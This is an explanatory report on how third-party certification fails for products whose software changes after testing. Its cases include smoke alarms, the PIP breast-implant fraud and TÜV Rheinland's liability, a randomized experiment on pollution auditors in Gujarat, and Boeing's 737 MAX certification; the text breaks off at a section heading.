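# How Third-Party Testing Laboratories Fail When They Certify Software That Changes

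## How accredited testing works and why changing software strains it

In third-party certification, an organisation other than the maker checks a product against a published standard and vouches for the result. Smoke alarms, heart valves, cars, voting machines and the chips in bank cards all go through some form of it. Buyers and regulators depend on it because they can rarely test such products themselves, and because makers have an interest in passing their own. European law calls the procedure conformity assessment, which *Decision No 768/2008/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008) defines as the process of demonstrating whether a product, service, system or organisation fulfils specified requirements.

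Accredited testing was developed for products that do not change after they leave the factory. Many of the products it now covers run on software, which manufacturers keep updating after sale, sometimes weekly and often for good reasons, such as fixing a security flaw. A certificate describes the product as it was when tested. How useful the certificate remains after fifty updates depends on the details of the system.

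### One smoke alarm, from standard to certificate

For a battery smoke alarm sold in Denmark, accredited testing starts with a standard, EN 14604, which sets out what a household smoke alarm must do and how to test it. *EN 14604:2005* (iTeh Standards, 2005) covers tests of sensitivity in a smoke tunnel, repeatability, power supply, electrical safety, marking, and whether the alarm's response depends on the direction of the smoke. It does not cover radio links between alarms.

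A testing laboratory tests sample alarms for a fee, usually paid by the maker. A certification body then uses the test results and audits to decide whether the product meets the standard, and issues the certificate. In this case, the certification body was the Dutch arm of BSI, a British standards and certification group. BSI's *Certificate of Constancy of Performance* (2019) names the holder (Sikkerthjem, a firm in Roskilde), the factory (in Ningbo, China) and the model (DYG06B). It also lists 33 requirements, from fire sensitivity to sulphur dioxide corrosion, each marked "Pass", and none of the entries mentions software.

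BSI acted as a notified body, a certification body that an EU member state has designated to assess products under an EU law. It followed a route called System 1, under which the maker runs its own factory controls and tests samples to a set plan, according to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 568/2014* (2014). The notified body assesses the product's performance, inspects the plant at the start, and continues to check the factory controls after certification. Checks after certification are called surveillance. A stricter route, System 1+, adds tests on samples that the certifier takes from the factory or warehouse. Under System 1, the certifier's later checks concern the factory more than the alarm. The Commission also dropped an earlier reference to constant surveillance because, it said, notified bodies could not carry it out and in practice did not.

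If surveillance turns up a problem, the certifier can suspend or withdraw the certificate, but getting products back from users requires a recall. Public authorities' own tests sometimes lead to one. In January 2025, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) announced a recall of about 328,000 smoke alarms after one failed to sound in the agency's smoke tests, according to CPSC's *Three61 Recalls Samurai Mini Smoke Alarms* (2025).

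### What accreditation checks

Accreditation bodies formally recognise laboratories and certifiers as competent and impartial. In the EU, accreditation is a public task rather than a commercial one, according to the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026). Accreditation bodies in different countries accept one another's work under international agreements. Two global associations, ILAC and IAF, ran these agreements until 1 January 2026, when the Global Accreditation Cooperation took over with a single recognition arrangement in place of the former two (IAF, 2026). The British accreditation body, UKAS, states the principle as "accredited once, accepted everywhere". This also means that a careless certifier's mistakes reach every market that accepts its certificates.

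Accreditation bodies judge laboratories against ISO/IEC 17025, which ISO/IEC (2017) summarizes as covering competence, impartiality and consistent operation. They judge product certifiers against ISO/IEC 17065. The *ISO/IEC 17065 Sample Checklist* (2021) from IAS, an American accreditation body, covers that standard clause by clause. A certifier may not design, make or maintain the products it certifies, or advise clients on them. It must not let commercial pressure compromise its impartiality. People who took no part in the evaluation must review the file and decide whether to certify the product. Testing must meet ISO/IEC 17025, though a certifier may use a client's own laboratory if it manages the work in a way that gives confidence in the results.

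All of this concerns the organisation that does the certifying, and an accredited laboratory can meet every requirement while running a poor test. ISO/IEC (2012) deliberately leave the quality of the test out of the standard, stating in the introduction that it sets no requirements for certification schemes, the rules under which a certifier handles a given class of product. A certifier may own the scheme it works under. Some schemes consist of one test of a specimen with no later checks, although periodic surveillance is compulsory when the certifier lets the maker keep putting a mark on the product itself, as UL does with its safety mark in the United States. The certifier must also confine its demands to the scope of the certification, so an engineer who suspects a fault outside that scope has no basis in the standard for insisting on a repair. The files stay confidential unless the client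 agrees to release them or the law requires it, which keeps most outsiders from repeating the assessment.

### What a certificate attaches to

Strictly speaking, a test result applies only to the units tested. In the American recall, one alarm failed among those the CPSC tested, and a laboratory that tested other units might have found nothing wrong.

Most certificates cover more than the sample tested. In a type examination, such as the one in the European Union's *Annex VIII Conformity assessment procedures*, a notified body examines a product's technical design, and the certificate then covers the type. The body's conclusion applies to later units only if factory controls keep them consistent with the sample.

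Other certificates cover the maker's quality system, the procedures by which a firm designs, builds and inspects what it sells. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), on medical devices, lets notified bodies examine the technical files of medium-risk devices by sampling, provided that they examine every device covered before the certificate expires, which can take five years. A device may so be on sale for years before anyone outside the firm examines its file. The certificate that TÜV Rheinland gave the French maker of the PIP breast implants also covered the firm's quality system.

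For software, the natural unit is the version. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's 2024 law on the security of products with digital elements, every download of a version counts as having reached the market at the same initial moment, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Software is in one respect easier to certify than a smoke alarm, because all copies of a version are identical and testing one is enough. But software changes from month to month, and factory inspection exists to catch differences between individual units of hardware.

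BSI's smoke-alarm certificate has no expiry date. It stays valid as long as the standard, the product, the assessment methods and plant conditions are not "modified significantly". This rule is workable for an alarm with a fixed circuit in a plastic case.

### Four kinds of adaptive software

The Nest Protect, an American smoke alarm that went on sale in November 2013, connected to the internet and had a feature called Nest Wave that let people silence some alerts by waving an arm. According to CPSC's *Nest Labs Recalls to Repair Nest Protect Smoke CO Alarms* (2014), activity near the alarm during a fire could keep it from sounding immediately. TechRadar's *Nest Protect smoke alarm not formally recalled as software update goes out* reports that Nest had discovered the fault itself and stopped sales. The repair for about 440,000 alarms was an automatic update that switched the feature off,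 so connected alarms became a slightly different and safer product without anyone touching them.

This kind of patching is the most familiar case of adaptive software, meaning software whose behaviour changes after certification. Engineers write and release new code. The change has a date and a version number, and a reviewer with access to the code can see which lines differ.

Retraining by the maker is harder to review. The behaviour of machine-learning software depends on numerical parameters fitted to data, and the maker can refit them to newer data and release the result under a new version number. A reviewer can learn little about how the product's behaviour has changed by comparing the old and new parameters, so somebody has to run the tests again.

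Some products continue to learn after delivery, adjusting their parameters based on the data each unit receives. Units that were identical when shipped come to differ from each other and from the specimen the laboratory tested, so the certificate can no longer identify one version they all share.

Software can also change its behavior at run time while its code and parameters stay fixed. Its behavior may depend on temperature, location, load or, as in Volkswagen's diesel cars, signs that a test is under way. The product on sale is then bit-for-bit identical to the one in the laboratory. A rule that requires retesting after each update won't catch this behavior, because no update occurs. Tests under more varied conditions, preferably ones the maker cannot predict, are more likely to reveal it.

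### Four ways for a certificate to fail

Regulatory capture occurs when an overseer serves the interests of those it oversees, through money, careers, information or dependence. The ordinary rules of certification make it possible. Under the procedure in nlfnorm.cz's *Modul E1*, the maker applies to a notified body "of its choice", and ISO/IEC 17065 lists paying fees as an example of what a client must do to hold a certificate. The EU's medical device rules forbid notified bodies to advertise themselves as quicker, easier or less stringent than their rivals, which suggests legislators thought they might compete on those terms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) raises the same concern about future auditors of AI companies and proposes standard terms of engagement to stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor. Researchers have measured how this auditee-pays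 model, in which the audited firm chooses and pays its auditor, affects honesty among environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Test-set gaming does not require the certifier's cooperation. The maker gets a product to do well on a known test without giving it the quality the test should measure. EN 14604 describes its test methods to both makers and laboratories, because makers need to know what to build. A cynical maker could tune an alarm to those tests and neglect fires that differ from the test fires.

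A certificate is outdated if it remains formally valid after the product it describes has changed. This can happen without anyone cheating. For AI systems, Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion may become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks".

An honestly conducted test can also miss a fault that was there all along. The Nest hazard was easy to overlook because it required a fire, a person moving nearby and an enabled feature at the same moment.

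These failures need different fixes, even though each ends with a certified product that does not do what it was certified to do. Changing how auditors are paid does not fix an outdated certificate, and rerunning the same tests on every update misses the same flaws each time.

### Retest everything, or almost nothing

Requiring a new test of every change would delay fixes that make products safer. Nest's update removed a hazard from people's homes. If a laboratory had needed to examine the altered alarm first, the hazard would have remained until the examination was finished. The delay is worse for a security hole, because attackers may already know about it. EU medical device law comes fairly close to requiring a new test of every change. Manufacturers must submit plans for changes to an approved design to the notified body for prior approval, and the notified body checks how significant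 the changes are. These assessments take time, and the European Union (2026) set timelines for them in Regulation 2026/977, which suggests that waiting had become a problem in its own right.

The loose alternative is to exempt small changes and retest only after a substantial change, one large enough under the applicable rule to require a new assessment. Whether a change is retested then depends on who decides what is small. ISO/IEC 17065 requires the maker, as the certifier's client, to report without delay any changes that "may affect" its ability to conform. The maker therefore judges first, and the certifier learns only of the changes the maker considers relevant. The certifier may then conclude that no new evaluation is necessary.

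The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (2024) defines the threshold more fully. A later modification is substantial if the maker did not foresee it in the initial risk assessment and it may mean that the product no longer meets the essential security requirements. The recitals add that a new feature that widens the openings for attack can count as substantial even when the maker ships it with a security fix. According to Cooley's *The New Blue* (2022), the EU's general guide to its product rules has a comparable three-point test for software updates.

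Such definitions narrow the maker's discretion but don't remove it. The law firm CMS explains in its *2022 Blue Guide* that whoever modifies a product so substantially that it counts as new takes on all the duties of an original manufacturer, including new technical documentation and a new declaration of conformity. A firm facing these duties has a reason to call the change minor or to put off making it. A stricter rule can therefore lead to both late repairs and under-reported changes.

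### Illustration: 52 weekly updates

Even a small risk per update can quickly make a certificate unreliable. Suppose a manufacturer releases an update every week, and each has an independent 2% chance (an invented figure) of breaking one certified property, such as an alarm's sensitivity to smoke. The probability that the property survives all 52 updates in a year is 0.98⁵², or about 35%. It drops below one half at the 35th update. If updates were monthly, the probability after a year would be about 78%. A European medical device certificate can run for five years, and over that period weekly updates would reduce the probability to about 0.5%.

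Updates to one product are not independent, because the same engineers make them to the same code, so risk clusters by maker. Suppose half of all makers test their releases carefully and never break the property, while the other half break it with a probability of 4% a week. The average is still 2%, but about 56% of products now get through the year intact, including all of the careful makers' products and about 12% of the careless makers'. The certificates look the same, so a buyer cannot tell from one whether the maker is careful.

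Interactions between updates, by contrast, would make the 35% estimate too optimistic if they often caused failures. Two changes that are harmless separately may break the property together, and 52 updates make 1,326 pairs.

The formula also gives the chance that the property never broke. The chance that it holds at the end of the year can be higher, because a later update can fix what an earlier one broke. If the maker had a one-in-five chance each week of finding and fixing a break, the property would be intact at year's end about 91% of the time, with the same 2% risk per update. That much higher figure depends entirely on someone testing the product after the certificate is issued. Under System 1, the route that BSI's smoke alarm took, the maker is responsible for the routine testing of later samples.

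## TÜV Rheinland and the PIP breast implants

From 2002 to 2010 the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with a silicone gel that it had never submitted for approval. The implants carried the CE mark, a maker's declaration that a product meets EU requirements, based on certificates from TÜV Rheinland, a German testing and certification group. The scandal affected about 300,000 women in as many as 65 countries, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). The lawsuits over PIP produced the leading rulings on what a notified body has to look for, and the scandal helped bring about the rules under which notified bodies now certify all medical devices, including software.

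### What TÜV Rheinland agreed to check

PIP hired TÜV Rheinland to assess its quality system and examine the design file for its implants, according to the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a judgment of France's highest civil court. TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system in October 1997 and renewed the approval three times. It examined the design file later, after the EU moved breast implants into Class III, the highest risk class for medical devices. It issued design certificates in March 2004 and May 2009. The design file named a filler gel from the American supplier NuSil.

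Criminal investigators later established that PIP had begun using a different gel in October 2002. When TÜV Rheinland certified the design, PIP had not followed it for well over a year.

Neither task included testing finished implants. Under the 1993 medical devices directive, then in force, the manufacturer was responsible for running the quality system, and the notified body was responsible for checking that it did. To check this, an auditor mostly compares written procedures with the resulting records. For example, if a procedure requires staff to log each batch of gel, the auditor looks for the log.

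TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017). When PIP's employees learned of an audit, they hid the unapproved gel, and the company removed its purchases of that gel from the computerised purchasing records. It then gave the auditors a design file, batch files and manufacturing instructions that all described the NuSil gel, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023). The documents agreed with one another and with the approved procedure because PIP had written all of them.

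French regulators inspected PIP's factory in March 2010, after reports of problems with the implants increased and the company gave inconsistent answers about them, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2017). They found that PIP had been using industrial-grade silicone instead of the medical-grade silicone its specification required, and suspended sales on 29 March. PIP went into liquidation the next day, and TÜV Rheinland suspended PIP's certificates. The French health ministry advised women to have the implants removed as a precaution. A British report in 2012 found that PIP implants ruptured at twice the rate of other implants, according to DW.

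A French court convicted PIP's managers of fraud in 2013 and sentenced the founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison. The criminal courts counted TÜV Rheinland among the victims. With PIP insolvent, patients and distributors sued the certifier.

### The missing gel

PIP concealed its purchases of unapproved gel by deleting them from its records, but it did not invent purchases of the approved gel from NuSil, so the records still showed a shortfall. Its orders from NuSil fell sharply from 2002. In 2004 it bought no NuSil gel, yet it made about 20,000 implants of the certified type.

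TÜV Rheinland's auditors were on site from 24 to 26 November 2004. The Cour de cassation noted that the auditors had checked the purchasing department during their visits and had told criminal investigators that verifying the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in a surveillance audit. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021) had concluded that they should have noticed an obvious discrepancy, over several years, between the gel bought and the implants made. The discrepancy would have called for unannounced visits, which would have exposed the fraud because PIP hid the gel only when it expected auditors. Asking NuSil how much gel it had delivered would also have exposed it.

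TÜV Rheinland replied that such a comparison is harder than it sounds. An auditor would have had to separate one NuSil gel from the many other materials PIP bought, including other NuSil products, count only the implants that used it, and allow for existing stock and cancelled orders. The firm argued that no auditor would do this without grounds for suspicion, and that it had none. It cited a report in which French health authorities put the cumulative rupture rate of PIP's silicone implants at around 0.04% for 2002 to 2007, in line with other makers' products. The rate rose only at the end of 2009.

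These points are fair for a year in which purchases were merely low, but weaker for 2004, when purchases were zero and production continued. A stockpile large enough to explain that would have been easy to ask about and inspect. TÜV Rheinland (2023) has maintained that a private body with its means could not have detected the fraud, and that it certified PIP's quality management system and never tested the implants. It describes its role accurately, but the comparison the French judges had in mind could be made without testing implants, using purchasing records that PIP had not falsified on this point.

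### When a notified body has to look

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, arguing that it would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at PIP's invoices and delivery notes. A German appeal court rejected her claim. It held that certification did not serve to protect patients, and that regular announced visits were enough when nothing suggested improper production. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU's highest court what the 1993 directive required.

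The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to visit unannounced, to examine devices or to read the manufacturer's business records. The directive provided only that it "may" pay unannounced visits. But the directive also required notified bodies to suspend or withdraw certificates when a manufacturer no longer met the requirements, and that obligation would be "a dead letter" if they were free to ignore warning signs. A notified body therefore had to stay alert and, if it had evidence that a device might not comply, take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations.

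The court disagreed with the German judges and said that certification was meant to protect the end users of the devices. That purpose did not by itself give patients a right to compensation. The directive did not address compensation, so any such right depended on each country's own law.

Under the ruling, a notified body had no general duty to examine business records, which held the best evidence against PIP. A certifier that didn't examine them would therefore miss the evidence that obliged it to act. French judges avoided this problem by finding that the auditors had in fact checked the purchasing department. The German courts had started from a different account, in which TÜV Rheinland never inspected business records between 1998 and 2008. That difference may explain part of what followed, since the same legal test produces different answers depending on what the auditors had seen.

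### Opposite outcomes in Germany and France

TÜV Rheinland says German courts dismissed the claims in more than 240 decisions, the last of them by a regional court in Darmstadt in September 2023. It says courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain also ruled in its favour.

In November 2013, the commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable, reasoning that the auditors' job was easy because PIP was allowed to use only one gel, as CMS's *French PIP/TÜV decision* explains. The Aix-en-Provence appeal court reversed that judgment in July 2015, so around 1,700 women had to repay their compensation, according to AP's *French Court Overturns Breast Implant Ruling*. The Cour de cassation overturned the appeal court's decision in October 2018. By then, the Toulon court had ruled against TÜV Rheinland again in separate suits.

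Three appeal courts reached different results in the first five months of 2021. In January, the Versailles court cleared TÜV Rheinland, finding that the firm had known of nothing that pointed to non-compliant implants. In February, the Aix-en-Provence court, which had sided with the firm in 2015, held it liable to 13,456 women and confirmed a provisional payment of €3,000 to each. It rejected claims from 6,205 others because their documents did not establish that they had the certified model. In May, the Paris court found the firm liable only from September 2006, when in the court's view the evidence could have led the firm to do more, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021). Many women who had received their implants before then were not compensated.

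On 25 May 2023 the Cour de cassation confirmed that TÜV Rheinland and its French subsidiary, whose auditors had taken part in the visits, had failed in their duties. But it set aside the order to compensate everyone. The Aix-en-Provence judges had blamed the auditors for PIP's use of the CE mark from April 2001, although they had found that the fraud began in late 2002 and that the auditors should have noticed the missing gel in November 2004. The Cour de cassation sent the case to the Lyon appeal court to decide what harm the failure had caused. The date matters to the claimants because an auditor's lapse in late 2004 cannot have caused a woman to receive an implant in 2003. TÜV Rheinland noted that Lyon's judgments could also go back to the Cour de cassation.

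Some awards have been much higher than the provisional €3,000. In an earlier 2023 ruling, the Aix-en-Provence court ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay 13 women an average of €16,555 each, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023).

### The hip implant that did not exist

PIP had deceived its certifier, but in 2012 the medical journal BMJ and the Daily Telegraph, a British newspaper, tested how notified bodies would treat a maker that disclosed the danger. Their reporters posed as a Chinese device company and invented an all-metal hip replacement, the Changi TMH, modelled on a hip that its maker had recalled worldwide. Their file reported tests in which the implant released potentially toxic levels of metal ions into the body. They took the file to 14 notified bodies in five countries and asked for quotations, as Medical Xpress'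 *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012) describes.

Slovak and Czech bodies gave the hip provisional approval, according to Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation*. An official at ITC, the Czech body, told the reporters that it was on the side of manufacturers and "not on the side of patients". EVPU, the Slovak body, offered to "cross the line" and advise on the application, although the rules banned such consulting. A Hungarian body said its clients rarely, if ever, failed. Only a few of the 14 said they would insist on a clinical study. Prices for a certificate ranged from €2,750 to €50,000.

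The search also led the reporters to the Czech body's Korean partner in Seoul. Cohen (2012), in *Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval*, says its staff gave them a sales pitch and effectively guaranteed that the hip would reach the European market. The firm had more than 1,000 clients.

ITC answered that it complied with the law. SGS, a large certifier also named in the coverage, said it would have caught the problem in its technical review and denied the hip a certificate, according to Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business*. SGS may be right. The approvals were provisional, and much of what the reporters recorded was sales talk from 14 of the more than 70 bodies then operating, so the exercise can't establish a failure rate for the system. The findings were still alarming, because approval from one lenient body was enough to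 open the whole European market.

### Unannounced audits and a shortage of certifiers

In September 2013 the European Commission introduced interim measures, partly in response to PIP. The measures called on notified bodies to make unannounced inspections and check samples, limited what they could subcontract, and tightened the rules on conflicts of interest, according to CMS.

The medical device regulation of 2017 made unannounced audits compulsory. A notified body must carry one out at least once every five years, without disclosing its plan for these visits to the manufacturer, and must test a sample of devices or of the production run. For Class III devices, the auditors must also check, where appropriate, that the quantities of material bought or produced match the number of finished devices. TÜV Rheinland had argued in court that nobody could expect this check without prior suspicion.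 PIP's fraud lasted more than seven years, so these rules would have required at least one unannounced visit during that time, but a similar fraud could still run for almost five years before the first visit.

The EU also changed how it supervises notified bodies. Experts from the Commission and from other member states now join the national authority in assessing each candidate. Existing bodies had to apply for designation again under the new regulation.

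Tougher standards and cross-checks between countries had already cut the number of notified bodies from 81 to 56 before the new regulation took full effect, according to The Irish Times' *Medical devices often allowed onto market without human tests*. The count under the regulation itself started very low and had reached 51 by December 2025, with 19 under a companion law on diagnostic tests, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). The fall is only weak evidence that the careless bodies left, since a competent body may also have decided that reapplying was not worthwhile.

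The regulation took effect in May 2021 and required more clinical evidence, including for devices already on sale. A small group of certifiers had to reassess products that a larger group had approved under easier rules, and manufacturers were often unprepared. To keep hospitals from losing devices they needed, the EU extended the transition to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the risk class. Some devices can therefore stay on the market under the old directive's certificates for more than seven years after the regulation took effect.

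The European Commission evaluated the new rules and found that they had made devices safer, but that compliance costs were often disproportionate. It also found that the process for designating certifiers was slow and fragmented, which limited their number and led to uneven supervision. The Commission has since proposed revising the rules while keeping the notified bodies and leaving member states responsible for them.

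## Reviewers paid by the firms they review, in Gujarat and at Boeing

PIP got its implants past TÜV Rheinland by hiding the evidence. A firm that chooses and pays its own reviewer may not need to hide anything, because the reviewer can lose money by reporting what it finds. Four economists tested this idea on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat by changing how the auditors got their work and measuring the pollution independently. Reviewers were even closer to the firm at Boeing, the American aircraft maker, where the company's own employees checked parts of the 737 MAX on behalf of the US regulator.

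### When an honest report pays

Suppose an auditor finds that a client has broken a rule. If the auditor reports it, the client may hire someone else next year. If the auditor keeps quiet, somebody may find out and impose a penalty. For an auditor who cares only about money, the honest report pays only if

p × F > B

where p is the chance of being caught in a false report, F is the penalty for it, and B is the business lost by displeasing the client.

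In an invented example, losing the client would cost the auditor €20,000, the penalty for a false report is €200,000, and the chance of being caught is 5%. The expected penalty is then €10,000, so the auditor comes out €10,000 ahead by lying. A regulator could remove this incentive by raising the chance of detection above 10% or the penalty above €400,000, although a small audit firm may not have €400,000 to lose. The regulator could also choose the auditor itself and forbid the client to dismiss it. An honest report would then cost the auditor roughly nothing, and even a 5% chance of being caught would be enough to make lying a losing choice.

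The inequality leaves out some of the temptation. A reputation for leniency brings in other clients, so B can exceed the value of one contract. An auditor who has already decided what to write can also save money by skipping the measurements. But some auditors are honest even when they lose money by it, and some clients want a report that outsiders will believe.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat set up India's first system of third-party environmental audits. Plants likely to pollute heavily had to hire an audit firm, which visited for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled air and water, and sent its report to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. To limit conflicts of interest, the court barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and allowed the Board to decertify auditors who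 filed false reports.

According to *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), the regulator, auditors and plants in Gujarat all agreed that the audit reports were unreliable. Plants that disclosed the price paid an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors could not have been taking all the required readings. The regulator gave most reports only a cursory look, so inaccurate ones were unlikely to be caught.

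The economists worked with the Board on an experiment covering the audit years 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 plants subject to these private audits in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions, most of them small and medium-sized textile factories. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a new arrangement and left the other 240 under the old one.

The new arrangement had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
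- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, 45,000 rupees in the first year, which covered the cost of an average audit and left a small margin.
- Technical staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings at the same spots, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the staff would repeat.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the least accurate quarter 35,000, and those in between 40,000.

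Random assignment and central payment reduced B in the inequality, the repeat readings raised p, and the accuracy bonus raised F by up to 17,500 rupees per audit.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old arrangement, where the auditors did not know their readings might be checked. This let the researchers compare the auditors' readings with independent ones taken at the same plants at nearly the same time.

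### Reported and measured pollution

Under the old arrangement, about 44% of the repeat readings exceeded the legal limit, but the auditors put the figure at about 16%. The table compares the repeat readings with the auditors' reports for both groups. The figures for all pollutants are calculated from the regression estimates of Duflo and colleagues.

| Share of readings | Old arrangement | New arrangement |
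|---|---|---|
| All pollutants, over the limit: repeat readings | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| All pollutants, over the limit: auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Airborne particles, just under the limit: repeat readings | 18.9% | 14.5% |
| Airborne particles, just under the limit: auditors | 73.0% | 39.1% |

"Just under" here means between 75% and 100% of the limit. The auditors' particle readings clustered in that range, but the repeat readings did not. Both would have clustered there if plants had cleaned up just enough to comply, or if the Board had set the limit where most plants already were. Auditors even reported some very clean plants as just compliant, perhaps because making up an unremarkable number was cheaper than documenting a very low one.

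The new arrangement reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. It did not end them, as the remaining cluster of particle readings shows.

Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. Comparing each firm with itself helps show whether auditors behaved differently under the new rules or the better fee just attracted better auditors. Duflo and colleagues found that a reading was 18 percentage points less likely to appear as compliant when the same firm was working under the new rules. A stricter comparison, which subtracts the repeat reading from the auditor's, gives a difference in the same direction but is too imprecise to rule out chance. The evidence suggests that much of the dishonesty came from the terms of the job.

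About six months after the last audits, plants under the new arrangement also polluted less than the comparison plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures the typical spread of readings around their average). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the four economists' research network, reports a 28% reduction. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. The estimate depends partly on several extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the top 1% of readings nearly halves it. The researchers kept those readings because the plants had records of violations and other samples from them were also bad.

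The share of readings within the limit hardly rose, because the improvement came from the worst polluters. The Board's penalties probably explain this. It ordered or threatened closure, or cut off utilities, in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, but in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit. Once the auditors' reports became credible, the dirtiest plants had the most to fear. If the Board had never punished anyone, more honest audits might not have reduced pollution.

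### Parts the experiment could not separate

Every plant under the new arrangement got random assignment, central payment, the higher fee and the repeat readings together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed to the effect. The sample was too small to test them separately.

The evidence on the bonus is weaker. The bonus began only in the second year, and at that point the pollution that auditors reported jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the comparison group. This suggests that the bonus made reports more accurate, but only if nothing else changed for these auditors at the same time.

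Duflo and colleagues also argue that some parts of the package would do little alone. If a central fund pays but the plant still picks the auditor, the plant can still choose a lenient one. A higher fee without checks gives the auditor more money for the same false report, or more to share with the client. If repeat readings are the only change, an auditor who wants the plant's business again still benefits from a reputation for leniency. These arguments are plausible, but the experiment did not test them, and a regulator that copies only one part cannot count on the 80% reduction.

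The Board adopted much of the package statewide in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns auditors at random, so neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits a plant, and plants pay a fixed price. 3ie, a non-profit that supported the study, adds that academic auditors recheck the work, but does not list an accuracy bonus among the changes. J-PAL's account gives no measurements of how well the statewide scheme has worked. The original experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warned that the effect might fade, for instance if the people rechecking audits began to collude with the auditors.

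India has since introduced national audit rules, which took effect on 29 August 2025, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. They also provide for random assignment, but if an auditor and a government officer disagree, the officer's report prevails, subject to written reasons and senior approval. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, an analysis by two law students, argues that this replaces one opaque decision-maker with another while keeping the cost of both. Giving the officer the final say may also give a polluting plant a reason to focus on influencing the officer.

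### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

Gujarat's auditors worked for separate firms, but Boeing employees review Boeing's own designs. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft but lets manufacturers' employees do part of the work under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization. The employees in Boeing's unit, whom the FAA calls authorized representatives, check on the agency's behalf that designs meet its requirements.

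The FAA certified the first 737 MAX in March 2017. The aircraft had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could move the horizontal stabilizer, a surface at the tail, to push the nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

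On 29 October 2018, a false reading from that sensor triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 in Indonesia. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same fault and survived because an off-duty pilot in the cockpit realised which switches would cut power to the stabilizer. On 10 March 2019, another false reading brought down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later.

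### What Boeing told the FAA about MCAS

The most detailed account of the certification is the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, often in the language of a prosecutor, but it draws on internal Boeing documents and interviews with senior managers.

In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots react within four seconds. The committee found that four of the authorized representatives knew about this test, but found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

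At a meeting in June 2013, Boeing staff decided to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system that adjusts the stabilizer. According to the minutes, calling it a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". An authorized representative agreed to the plan.

In March 2016, the two senior managers of the MAX programme approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabilizer further at low speed, because the aircraft did not yet handle well enough near a stall to meet FAA requirements. Its maximum movement of the stabilizer in one activation rose from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Boeing later acknowledged that it had run several of its tests only on the earlier, weaker version.

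Within hours of that approval, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the flight crew's operating manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps. The FAA was partly to blame for not knowing, because its offices shared information poorly and did not ask Boeing enough questions.

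Some authorized representatives did raise the right concerns. One asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In 2016, a representative asked how pilots would cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing did not properly address these concerns, and the representative who raised the 2016 concern did not pass it on to the FAA.

Much of this silence seems to have been legal. The House Transportation Committee says that Boeing had no duty to share the simulator result, and a draft FAA review in early 2019 concluded that Boeing's handling of MCAS had complied with the regulations. A representative who said nothing could therefore expect almost no penalty, so even a small risk of annoying a manager could be enough reason to stay quiet.

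### Pressure on the representatives

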